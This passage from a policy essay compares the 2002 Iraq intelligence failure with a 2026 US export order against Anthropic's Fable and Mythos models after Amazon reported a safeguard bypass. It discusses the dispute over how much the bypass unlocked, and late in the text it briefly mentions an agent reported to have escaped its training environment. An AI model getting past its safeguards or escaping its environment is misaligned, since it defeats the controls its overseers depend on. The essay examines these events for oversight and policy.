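Other officials talked mostly about the bypass and Anthropic's attitude. David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had been in charge of AI policy, said publicly that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks also said the government acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware. An unnamed senior official accused the company of "recklessness". Another told Politico that officials had spent hours "begging them" to cooperate, according to the privacy association IAPP.

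A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The two accounts may describe the same calls. If officials asked the company to take the model down in 90 minutes without giving details, and the company replied that the problem sounded minor, one side could honestly remember a refusal and the other a request for information.

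The factual dispute, over how much the bypass let people do, matters more. Fox Business reported that the bypass unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued that evening, that the technique was narrow and had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws. It also said that outside testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's protections before the launch without finding a bypass that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

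Anthropic then tested other models on the flaws from Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says several weaker models found the same flaws. Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could do this too, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7.

The comparison is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration did not require Mythos-level skill. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have produced, since a researcher who gets past a filter may stop after proving the point. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself, with hundreds of millions of users' access at stake. Its claim that the bypass was narrow may well be right, but an outsider would want a government tester to have tried to widen it.

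Developers and officials had no common scale for describing a bypass, which was part of the trouble. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first two. Officials who believed that it unlocked all of Mythos's capabilities would have scored it high on both, which would at least have made the disagreement visible.

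### The suspicion of political leverage

Anthropic had already quarrelled with the administration over its refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February and March, the Pentagon and the president declared the company a supply chain risk and told agencies to stop using its products. When the export order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that each passing day showed the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Many people therefore wondered whether the order was really about hacking.

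Few commentators asserted that the order was illegitimate. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that people were speculating. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly worked for the administration, told his followers much the same, according to Fortune (2026). Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* criticizes the administration's record of punishing opponents most harshly, but accepts that the action "may have been legitimate". Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding.

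Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that a White House official said the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the order. Officials had also considered export controls earlier, over security concerns, when Anthropic gave a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos. They dropped the idea after Anthropic withdrew access, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026). That episode could explain why the order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. The Amazon report does not explain Mythos 5's inclusion. The partners who had Mythos were already using it with fewer protections.

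In late August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic was unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes the judge rejecting the "empty invocation of national security" as a licence to retaliate, and US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's supporting record as "slim". The ruling makes the suspicion about the June order more reasonable but does not confirm it, because it concerned a different measure by a different department.

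One would expect an abrupt order with little published evidence from officials bent on punishing Anthropic, but also from officials who were frightened and in a hurry. Secrecy about Iraqi purchases was ambiguous evidence in the same way. A technical assessment dated before 5:21 on 12 June would help to separate the two explanations, but none is public.

### Which question, and who tested what

Officials gave at least four reasons for the order, and each implies a different way for it to end.

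| Reason | Who gave it | What should have ended the order |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign military intelligence might use the models | Lutnick, in the letter | Evidence that such users could not get access |
| Researchers had bypassed Fable's protections | Sacks | A fix for the bypass |
| The government's own computer systems were not ready | An official, to Axios | Better defences, perhaps within weeks |
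| Anthropic did not take the problem seriously | A senior official, to Fox Business | A promise to cooperate |

The second reason is about a model's protections and the fourth is about a company's conduct. The third would apply to any model with the same skills, however good its protections were. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that an anonymous official in effect described a capability threshold after the event, saying that other models did not reach the level Mythos had set and that any that did would have to go through the administration.

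Amazon's report directly supported only the claim that a bypass existed. To get from there to a worldwide restriction, officials also had to judge that the technique would work for more than the tasks Amazon had shown, that the result would exceed what other models already offered, that a foreign intelligence service would get hold of it, and that shutting out every foreigner was the way to prevent this. They published no odds for these judgements. The regulation uses the legal standard of "unacceptable" risk, which does not show whether officials thought the chance was 2% or 60%.

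It is also unclear how many sources they had. Fox Business wrote that Amazon and five other companies had found the workaround. Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential bypass. The six companies would be strong confirmation if each had found the workaround separately, but would count as only one source if they had all read the same report. A member of Congress had no way of knowing which had happened.

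No one has publicly explained what the government tested before it acted. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the department's export bureau, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's AI testing unit. In S&P Global's account (2026), he did not say that the centre had examined the bypass before the letter went out.

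The centre did test Fable's protections at some point. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tried both the original version and the improved one, and agreed that the protections were "extraordinarily strong". If they reached that view of the original version before 12 June, it would be awkward for the government, though strong protections can still have a flaw. But this account comes from Anthropic, which benefits from it, and doesn't say when the researchers reached their view.

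### Dissent without a place to put it

The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary applications for export licences. Kessler told the committee that the Anthropic letter had received no such review and required none, because "is informed" letters follow a different process. In 2002 the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the claim that Iraq's aluminium tubes were meant for uranium centrifuges. Nobody knows whether either agency would have objected to the June order, but neither had a document in which to record an objection.

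Commerce did not act entirely alone, since the National Cyber Director and the Treasury Secretary took part in the calls that day. But they were trying to get a company to comply, and their part in the calls does not show that they checked the evidence for the order.

Kessler's statement that no review was required is also open to argument. In a letter on 18 June, four House members, two from each party, had asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for identifying an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler's reported answer covered "is informed" letters, only one of the two powers Lutnick had cited.

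The outside experts who signed the open letter dissented publicly and by name. But most of them could know about the demonstration they were disputing only from Anthropic's description, which limits how much the number of signers counts as evidence.

### What Congress and the public could see

The government did not publish the letter or its reasons, but Bloomberg obtained the letter and printed it on 16 June. Amazon said it does not share the details of its discussions with governments, so the fullest public account of Amazon's findings comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play them down. Readers had no official paper comparable to the White Paper of October 2002, which was itself published with the caveats removed.

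The members asked good questions in their letter. Their twelve numbered requests included the technical evaluations, the names of the people who had prepared them, and the department's criteria for lifting the order. They also asked whether other public models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to respond. They wanted answers by 26 June and offered to hold a classified session if necessary. It is not publicly known whether Lutnick replied.

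The next recorded opportunity was the budget hearing on 14 July, two weeks after the order had ended. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked for more than twice the previous year's funding for enforcement and for 38 posts for engineers and other technical experts. His prepared remarks did not mention the Anthropic letter, but members raised it. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, was concerned that enforcement had become ad hoc, and Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before funding more enforcement.

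Kessler declined to confirm or deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He brought no assessment for members to read, and they had no good way to insist on one at a budget hearing.

### What ended the order

Lutnick set no expiry date for the order and did not specify what finding would release the company from it. When he partly relaxed the order on 26 June, he wrote that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate protections were in place. Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that it was unclear how the concerns had been addressed. Mythos, the version with fewer protections, came back first, but only for vetted users, which makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could use the model.

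By the end of the month, every reason in the table was arguably satisfied. Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refused more harmless programming requests. The executive order had given agencies until 2 July to prioritise defending their own systems. Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on release procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick cited these commitments as the reason for lifting the controls and kept the right to reimpose them.

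A repair to Fable's filter would address the problem in the Amazon report. A cautious official might also want a promise about future models, as might one seeking leverage, though such a promise does not address that problem. Because Lutnick did not say in June what would end the order, nobody can check whether the government ended it after getting what it needed or kept it in place to get more.

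### The request to OpenAI

Officials handled OpenAI's next models more gently. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before release.

OpenAI agreed, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol, the strongest version, was below the company's critical threshold for hacking. It had found bugs in two web browsers but had not turned them into a complete working attack unaided.

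| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| Form | Letter under export law, with penalties | Request |
| First users allowed | Approved organisations, for Mythos only | Approved partners |
| Known government testing | Old and new protections, at unstated dates | Further tests during the limited release |
| Time until the public had access | 19 days after the letter | 13 days after the limited release |

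The timing was much better, because nobody had yet built a business on GPT-5.6 when officials asked for the delay, but the evidence was no easier to see. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* found it unclear how officials chose which customers could have the model. Officials published no test results when the wider release went ahead.

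Axios called that wider release a "green light". A White House official objected that companies need no permission and that when to release a model is entirely their decision. A week later Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not. The request to OpenAI came two weeks after Anthropic had lost two models, though OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree.

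### Where Iraq is a poor guide

The Iraq resolution needed a majority in both houses, so any member could have withheld a vote until the agencies answered a question. Members of Congress had no such power over the June order, but they can influence the law behind it. Those voting on the Remote Access Security Act, which was still pending in June, would decide whether to clearly grant the department the authority it had just claimed, and could require a written assessment before the department used it.

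The disputed model was also available for testing. American analysts could not visit an Iraqi factory after 1998, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to Fable could repeat the demonstration, and Anthropic had compared the results with other models in less than three weeks. The government could have asked its own testing unit to do the same and published a page of conclusions without describing the technique. The lack of such a page is therefore harder to excuse than most of the gaps in the 2002 estimate.

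The order also did far less harm than the Iraq war. Customers lost access for 19 days, security teams in allied countries lost a useful tool, and some European lawmakers concluded that Washington held a "kill switch" over technology they relied on. Those losses were real, but officials could stop them with a letter. A government can reasonably act on thinner evidence when it can easily undo the decision, so a hold of a few days while someone tested the bypass would have been easy to defend. Lutnick's letter had no end date, which made it harder to justify.

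The Fable that came back on 1 July had a filter that the original lacked, so the reversal does not prove that the order was a mistake, and adding the filter does not prove that the danger was serious. Search teams in Iraq eventually established that there was no stockpile, but nobody can find out in the same way whether a foreign intelligence service would have used the bypass, because Anthropic took the model offline within hours and brought it back with the technique blocked.

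## Which safeguards would have changed the decision in 2002

Nobody can be certain how Congress would have voted on a better estimate. The best evidence is how people acted when they had better information. A safeguard could have led the agencies to a different judgement, such as that Iraq probably had no biological weapons, or to the same judgement with less confidence. It could also have changed the vote or prevented the war. But a safeguard that greatly improved the estimate might still have left the vote unchanged.

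### How many votes had to change

The resolution passed the Senate by 77 to 23. To defeat it, 28 senators would have had to switch, because 27 would have produced a tie for Vice President Dick Cheney to break. Only 29 Democrats had voted yes, so nearly all of them would have had to switch unless some Republicans did too. In the House, if all 81 Democrats who voted yes had voted no, the resolution would still have passed by 215 to 214.

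Some of the alternatives needed fewer members to switch their votes than defeating the war resolution did. Senator Byrd's 12-month limit would have passed if 18 of its opponents had switched. In the House, Spratt's proposal to authorise force only under a new Security Council resolution needed 58 switches, while defeating the war resolution needed 82. Levin's similar amendment in the Senate needed 26, almost as many as defeating the war resolution there.

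Losing the vote might not have stopped President Bush either, though it would have made going to war much harder. When he signed the resolution, he did not concede that he needed Congress's permission, and he stated that asking for it had not changed the executive branch's view of his constitutional power to use force.

### What better analysis would have concluded

Jervis argues in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have led them to fundamentally different conclusions. Jervis, a political scientist, had advised the CIA for decades and studied the Iraq failure for the government, so he was not a complete outsider, though he found many mistakes.

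Jervis thinks the analysts were guided less by particular reports than by what seemed plausible. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, still had money and trained scientists, and had obstructed inspectors for no obvious reason other than to hide weapons. After the war, investigators pieced together a much stranger explanation. Saddam had apparently given up his programmes for the time being, but wanted Iran and his opponents at home to think he might still have weapons, while also trying to persuade the United Nations to lift its sanctions. Jervis points out that nobody suggested this before the war, not even the war's opponents or analysts in the Arab world.

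The agencies had one strong hint from Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who defected in 1995 and told his interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material. The public, however, heard that the programmes were continuing. Jervis cannot explain why the agencies paid so little attention to Kamel's actual statement, which he thinks might at least have made them consider that Iraq had disarmed.

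Jervis is convincing about chemical weapons, where no agency dissented and old stocks were still unaccounted for. He is less convincing about biological weapons, where the estimate's firm claim depended mainly on Curveball, and about the nuclear programme, where the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented.

### Why less confidence might not change a vote

Suppose a member thinks there is a probability p that Iraq has the weapons. If it does, leaving it alone would cause an expected loss of L, and a war to remove them would cost C. She will vote for war if p × L is greater than C, so her threshold is:

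t = C / L

A member who thinks the loss would be ten times the cost of the war has a threshold of 10%. Restoring the caveats might lower her probability from 95% to 70%, but she would still vote yes. The same caveats would change the vote of a colleague who thinks the loss would be only 1.25 times the cost, because his threshold is 80%. These figures are invented and the formula assumes that a war would succeed, but they show why Bush's warning against waiting for "the final proof" was so useful to his side. The warning was an argument for a low threshold, which caveats do not affect.

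The table gives a rough estimate of what each safeguard would have done.

| Safeguard | Different judgement | Less confidence | Different vote, or no war |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time to write | Unlikely | Slightly | Unlikely |
| Checks on sources | Likely on biological weapons | Yes, on chemical weapons too | Possible, but doubtful |
| Outside review | Possible on the nuclear programme | Yes, on the nuclear programme | Doubtful |
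| Caveats kept in the White Paper | No | Yes, for the public and most members | A few votes |
| Dissenting agencies named in public | No | Yes, on the nuclear programme and drones | A few votes |
| Members read the whole estimate | No | Yes, mainly on the nuclear programme | A few votes |
| Authority tied to inspection results | Not in October, possibly by March | Yes, by March | The best chance, but far from certain |

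**More time** would have changed little, since the Senate committee did not blame haste for the main errors. Jervis thinks Tenet should have ordered an estimate much earlier, which might have led analysts to ask basic questions, but he doubts their answers would have been different.

**Checks on sources** would have changed the estimate's text most, by removing Curveball's reports. Jervis adds that these reports led the analysts of the chemical programme to raise their estimates and make them firmer, so two of the main claims, on biological and chemical weapons, would have been weaker. But a member of Congress who was told that Iraq "could have" biological weapons and "probably" had chemical ones might still have voted for war.

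**Outside reviewers** might have settled the dispute over the aluminium tubes, but would probably have accepted the rest.

The evidence on **caveats** is discouraging, because Congress received an important one just before it voted and it hardly affected the result. A few days after the White Paper came out, the CIA agreed, at senators' request, to declassify its judgement that Iraq was unlikely to start an attack with weapons of mass destruction in the foreseeable future unless Saddam feared an invasion. This judgement was probably more relevant to the decision than the size of the stockpile.

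Senator Dianne Feinstein's vote also raises doubts about whether **publishing or reading the dissents** would have changed the decision. She spent a day at the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna in August 2002 and came away convinced that Iraq had no active nuclear programme, but she still voted for the resolution. She gave this account in 2004, when it was convenient to have had doubts. If she remembered correctly, the estimate's most important dissent, on the nuclear programme, could not have changed her vote. The senators who said they had read the whole estimate were also divided on the resolution.

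**Tying the authority to inspections** would have made members vote again in March 2003, after inspectors had spent months finding very little. The British House of Commons voted in those circumstances and still approved the war by a large majority. British members were under heavy pressure from party leaders, and troops were already in place, as they would have been for a second American vote. The condition would have worked better if it had also required the agencies to reassess their judgements before the vote and explain why the inspectors were finding so little.

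Senator Jay Rockefeller, who had voted yes, said in PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004) that Congress would not have authorised the war "if we knew what we know now". Secretary of State Colin Powell, later asked whether he would have recommended an invasion if he had known there was no stockpile, said he did not know, but that the lack of one "changes the political calculus". Neither answer shows whether the safeguards would have changed the decision, because no amount of checking in October 2002 could have shown that the stockpile did not exist, though inspectors could have come closer given time.

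### Whether political pressure caused the errors

These safeguards would have helped only if analysts were free to use them. The Senate committee found no evidence that political pressure had changed their judgements on weapons. When its staff asked the analysts directly, none said it had. Admitting this in a Senate interview would have been hard, particularly with representatives of their own agencies in the room. Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of central intelligence who reviewed the CIA's work on Iraq, suggested that analysts who felt pressured might be "wiser than to come talk to you". But Pat Roberts, the committee's chairman, pointed out that the staff had also traced how the judgements developed over many years and found no unexplained jumps.

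Senators Rockefeller, Levin and Durbin approved the report but disputed this finding in additional views published with it. They argued that Cheney and other officials had publicly declared Iraq's guilt before the estimate existed and had kept sending analysts back to the same questions, though they did not claim that anyone had ordered analysts to change a conclusion. They cited the CIA's ombudsman for complaints about politicised analysis, who had told the committee that the "hammering" was harder than any he had seen in 32 years at the agency. Jessica Mathews, president of the Carnegie Endowment, also thought the pressure was obvious, citing officials' demands for raw intelligence and the separate intelligence unit they had set up in the Pentagon.

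Most of the specific evidence of pressure concerned Iraq's supposed links with al-Qaida. The ombudsman had been investigating a paper on that subject, and the analysts he interviewed firmly denied that anyone had pushed them into a conclusion they were uncomfortable with. The Los Angeles Times article *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* quotes a CIA terrorism official who had felt "intense pressure" but said it was "to ensure we got this one right".

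The agencies continued to deny that Iraq and al-Qaida were working together. Jervis considers this good evidence that they did not invent the weapons claims to please anyone, since they resisted on the subject where officials pushed hardest. But Feinstein suggested that officials had no need to push on weapons because they already liked the answer. If she was right, the lack of complaints from weapons analysts shows very little about what would have happened if they had disagreed.

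Jervis also compares agencies. Analysts at the State Department and the Air Force dissented, even though they worked in the parts of government closest to policy. Foreign services under no American pressure also believed that Iraq had weapons programmes, but this comparison is weaker than it looks because the services were not fully independent of one another. Germany had passed Curveball's reports to both Washington and London.

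In a 2011 article for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Joshua Rovner distinguishes direct pressure, such as bullying, from signals about which answers officials would welcome. He argues that American and British analysts were candid about what they didn't know until the middle of 2002, when their governments needed intelligence to win a public argument, and that the analysts then expressed much more certainty in their papers. He notes that no earlier American estimate had put Iraq's chemical stockpile above 100 tons. The new upper figure of 500 tons came from the size of the stockpile before the Gulf War, not from new information.

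The dates support Jervis on the nuclear and biological claims. Curveball's first reports and the CIA's view of the tubes came more than a year before the summer of 2002. Rovner has a better case on the chemical stockpile and the confident tone. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) judged that the change in the estimates "suggests, but does not prove" that officials had begun to influence the analysts unduly. The Robb-Silberman commission took a similar middle position. It found no case in which pressure had changed a judgement, but it described a climate that discouraged scepticism.

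Jervis and Rovner largely agree about the following winter, when the inspectors found nothing and the agencies did not reconsider. Both think politics helps to explain why. Rovner adds that the agencies had published their conclusions, so changing them would have meant admitting a mistake in public. Jervis quotes a CIA official's reply, sent the day before Powell spoke at the United Nations, to a colleague who doubted Curveball: "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curveball said".

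A rule about caveats or footnotes does not help an analyst who thinks nobody wants the answer. The Carnegie Endowment's remedy, which Congress did not adopt, was to give the director of central intelligence a fixed term, like the head of the Federal Reserve, of perhaps six years, so that a president could not remove the director for unwelcome advice.

### Whether the weapons drove the decision

Pillar (2006), in *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, goes further and argues that the intelligence on weapons "did not drive" the decision. From 2000 to 2005 he was the national intelligence officer for the region that includes Iraq. He accepts that the Clinton administration, Democrats in Congress and most Western governments also believed that Iraq had weapons, but many of them thought that deterrence was working and that inspections and sanctions were the best response. He concludes that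 the Bush administration must have had other reasons for war, mainly a desire to shake up the politics of the Middle East.

Part of Pillar's evidence comes from his own job coordinating the agencies' assessments of Iraq. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Pillar of Truth* (2006) highlights his statement that no policymaker in the administration asked him for an assessment until a year into the war. A reply from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2006) mocked his claims to insight from a "low-level position". That is unkind, but Pillar could see what officials asked for much better than why they chose war.

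Other evidence suggests that the decision came early. According to Jervis, Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, returned from Washington in July 2002 convinced that Bush wanted to remove Saddam by force. Dearlove said that officials were fixing the intelligence "around the policy." Jervis thinks this referred to al-Qaida, since Dearlove's own service agreed with the Americans about weapons, though the remark is often quoted as proof that officials falsified the weapons claims. On either reading, Dearlove thought the president had decided more than two months before the estimate existed.

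Arms Control Today's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* notes that Cheney was publicly saying Iraq had chemical and biological weapons before the agencies finished the estimate. Bush and his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, did not read all of the estimate at the time, according to an account quoted in *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on a political science blog.

The agencies also produced two papers in January 2003 on what might follow an invasion. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Rockefeller Unveils Phase II Report* (2007), a press release, quotes Rockefeller as saying that they gave the administration "plenty of warning" about the difficulties. The papers were much more accurate than the weapons estimate but did not stop the war, and they came three months after Congress had voted.

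Rovner describes a possible source whom the CIA did not pursue, Iraq's foreign minister, Naji Sabri. French intelligence had recruited Sabri, who reported through intermediaries that Iraq had no mobile biological factories and was at least 18 months from a crude nuclear warhead, even with imported material. Accounts conflict on what he said about chemical weapons. When a CIA officer tried to arrange a headquarters meeting about the reports, someone there told him the matter was no longer about intelligence but "about regime change".

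Pillar's argument fits the president and his closest advisers best. The weapons claims helped win over others who were still undecided. Powell called the stockpile "the final little piece" that made the threat seem present, and Blair's legal case depended on Iraq's failure to disarm. Many members of Congress gave the weapons as their reason for voting yes. Even if Bush wanted the war for other reasons, he needed the weapons claims to gain their support.

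The Chilcot inquiry found no evidence that the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the text of Britain's September 2002 dossier, but it concluded that British policy rested on flawed assessments that should have been challenged. Blair had already promised Bush in July 2002 that "I will be with you, whatever", and Britain joined the invasion before it had exhausted the peaceful options. To change the decision, a better assessment would have had to outweigh a commitment Blair had already made.

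### Governments that suspected Iraq and stayed out

If belief in the weapons had been enough to cause the war, more governments would have joined it. Brookings (2016) reports that Russia, China, Israel and France held views similar to those of the United States, and that Germany's intelligence service was the most pessimistic of all.

| Government | View of Iraq's weapons | Decision |
|---|---|---|
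| United States | Had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme | Invaded |
| Britain | Had chemical and biological weapons, with no definitive evidence that the tubes were nuclear | Invaded |
| Germany | Might build a nuclear weapon within three years | Opposed the war |
| France | "Probable possession" of weapons of mass destruction, in President Jacques Chirac's words | Wanted more inspections |
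| Canada | More doubtful, at least about the nuclear programme | Refused to join without a new Security Council resolution |

The government with the most alarming nuclear forecast stayed out of the war, while Britain, which was more cautious about the tubes, joined it. These governments differed much more over what to do about Iraq than over what weapons they thought it had. The historian Lawrence Freedman recalls in *War in Iraq* that many people denounced the war even while they assumed that the intelligence was largely correct.

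This shows that belief in the weapons was not sufficient for war, but it may have been necessary. None of the five governments invaded while believing that Iraq had disarmed, so the comparison cannot show whether Washington or London would have. The governments also faced different choices. Germany could not have invaded Iraq on its own, and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had campaigned against the war in the 2002 election. Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, had tied his decision to the Security Council, much as Levin and Spratt had wanted Congress to do. When the Council did not approve a new resolution, he kept Canada out without having to prove that the intelligence was wrong.

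### What the reforms achieved

In 2004 Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence, separate from the head of the CIA. Tenet had led both the CIA and the wider intelligence community, so he was supposed to settle disputes involving his own agency. Jervis thinks the Energy and State Departments' views on the tubes might have received more consideration under the new system. The same law required the agencies to arrange for red teams and other alternative analysis, and analytic standards followed in 2007.

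The November 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme was an early test. The agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. In 2005 they had been equally confident that Iran was determined to build such weapons. In the published key judgments, they explained what the confidence levels meant and stated, right beside the main claim, that the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council were only moderately confident that Iran had halted the entire programme. The main judgment has held up fairly well, since the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2015 that Iran's coordinated weapons work had taken place before the end of 2003, with some activities continuing until 2009.

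Many readers still took the headline of the Iran estimate to mean that the danger had passed. A footnote explained that "nuclear weapons program" meant weapon design and secret work on uranium, and did not include the enrichment that Iran had declared as civilian. Iran was continuing that enrichment, which is usually the hardest part of making a bomb. As in 2002, the first sentence of the summary had far more influence than the qualifications.

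The Iran estimate is also the best evidence that intelligence can affect a decision about war. Bush wrote in his memoirs that it had tied his hands on military action. He was already managing two wars, so he might not have attacked Iran anyway. But an unwelcome judgement, published in plain words before the president had committed himself, appears to have made a war harder to start. Rovner notes, however, that the controversy convinced some observers that the agencies were deliberately trying to constrain policy.

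In late 2021 American agencies correctly warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. French and German officials doubted that it would, partly because they remembered Iraq. But American officials also underestimated how well Ukraine would fight and expected the Russian army to do much better than it did. They thought it might take Kyiv within days.

These two cases cannot show that the reforms worked. The agencies had far better evidence in 2021 than in 2002, because satellite images showed Russian troops gathering at the border, and new intelligence largely explains why the Iran judgement changed. Jervis warns that people who study only failures cannot tell which habits cause them, because the same habits may be just as common in successes. A fair test would need to compare many estimates from before and after 2004, but most of them are still secret.

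The reforms did not protect officials who delivered unwelcome judgements. In May 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the acting head of the National Intelligence Council and his deputy after the council contradicted the administration's claim that Venezuela's government was directing a criminal gang in the United States. Her office said she was removing people who had politicised intelligence. Whoever was right, analysts now know that such a judgement can be followed by dismissal. The fixed term proposed by the Carnegie Endowment was meant to reduce that risk.

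### A shock and a plan that was ready

*Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers an explanation for the timing of the war. Before the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, it argues, several groups within the administration disagreed about foreign policy and none was dominant. One group, which included Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, wanted to use American power to topple hostile governments, and its allies had been calling for regime change in Iraq since the late 1990s. Iraq had nothing to do with the attacks, but they seemed to confirm this group's view of the world, and it had a plan ready. The public had not been demanding an invasion before the administration began to argue for one.

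The post is by a self-described non-expert, but its explanation fits much of the evidence. It accounts for the timing better than the weapons intelligence does, since analysts had suspected Iraq for years without anyone invading. It leaves out the 110 Democrats in Congress who voted yes and did not belong to the group. A commenter objects that it also ignores oil. Some of the change after the attacks may have been reasonable, because officials who had just seen thousands of people killed had reason to worry more about unlikely disasters.

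The author expects that an AI accident or attack, even one on the scale of 11 September, could have a similar effect. It might lead to extreme measures that do not address what went wrong, and give power to people who already wanted them. Serious misuse by criminals, for example, might give more influence to people mainly worried about AI escaping human control. They might then choose a bad policy or carry out a good one badly.

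A shock can also help opponents of regulation. Another commenter cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which alarmed American officials by training an excellent model with relatively little computing power. The commenter thinks the episode probably strengthened those who wanted looser export controls on chips, because it made the existing controls look useless, even though many people argued that it made them more important. Similarly, people who pointed out in 2002 that Iraq was not behind the September 11 attacks were correct, but they overlooked who was gaining influence.

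If this is right, safeguards that only improve assessments will do less than their supporters hope. They help a legislator estimate p, the probability that the threat is real. But a shock mainly lowers the threshold at which she will act, and a group with a finished plan decides which action she is asked to approve. In 2002, even a perfectly honest estimate would have gone to members who had a single detailed war resolution in front of them and an election in less than four weeks.

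An AI incident may be evidence about what legislators are asked to regulate, whereas the attacks of 2001 provided no evidence about Iraqi laboratories. OpenAI's report that an agent had escaped from its training environment was direct evidence of how that agent behaved, but the escape would be poor evidence for a bill about chip exports or biology. Legislators can ask the sponsors of an emergency measure which of its provisions would have prevented the incident that prompted it or limited the harm.

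They can also ask when the proposal was written. An old plan can still be a good one, and the forum post recommends preparing good plans before a crisis. But if the sponsors wanted the same measure a year earlier, members should check whether the incident has strengthened the reasons the sponsors gave then. In June 2026, for example, officials had already considered using export controls against Anthropic over a different matter before Amazon reported its bypass.

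Finally, a legislature can ask for an assessment of the proposed measure as well as of the threat. In 2002 Congress voted before the agencies had finished their papers on the possible consequences of an invasion. Before a vote on an AI bill, its supporters should have to explain what losses the measure would cause if the danger turned out to be small, who would carry it out, and what alternatives could be carried out as quickly. Committees could commission at least two workable plans from people who disagree, before there is pressure to act, so that members have a choice when they face that pressure.
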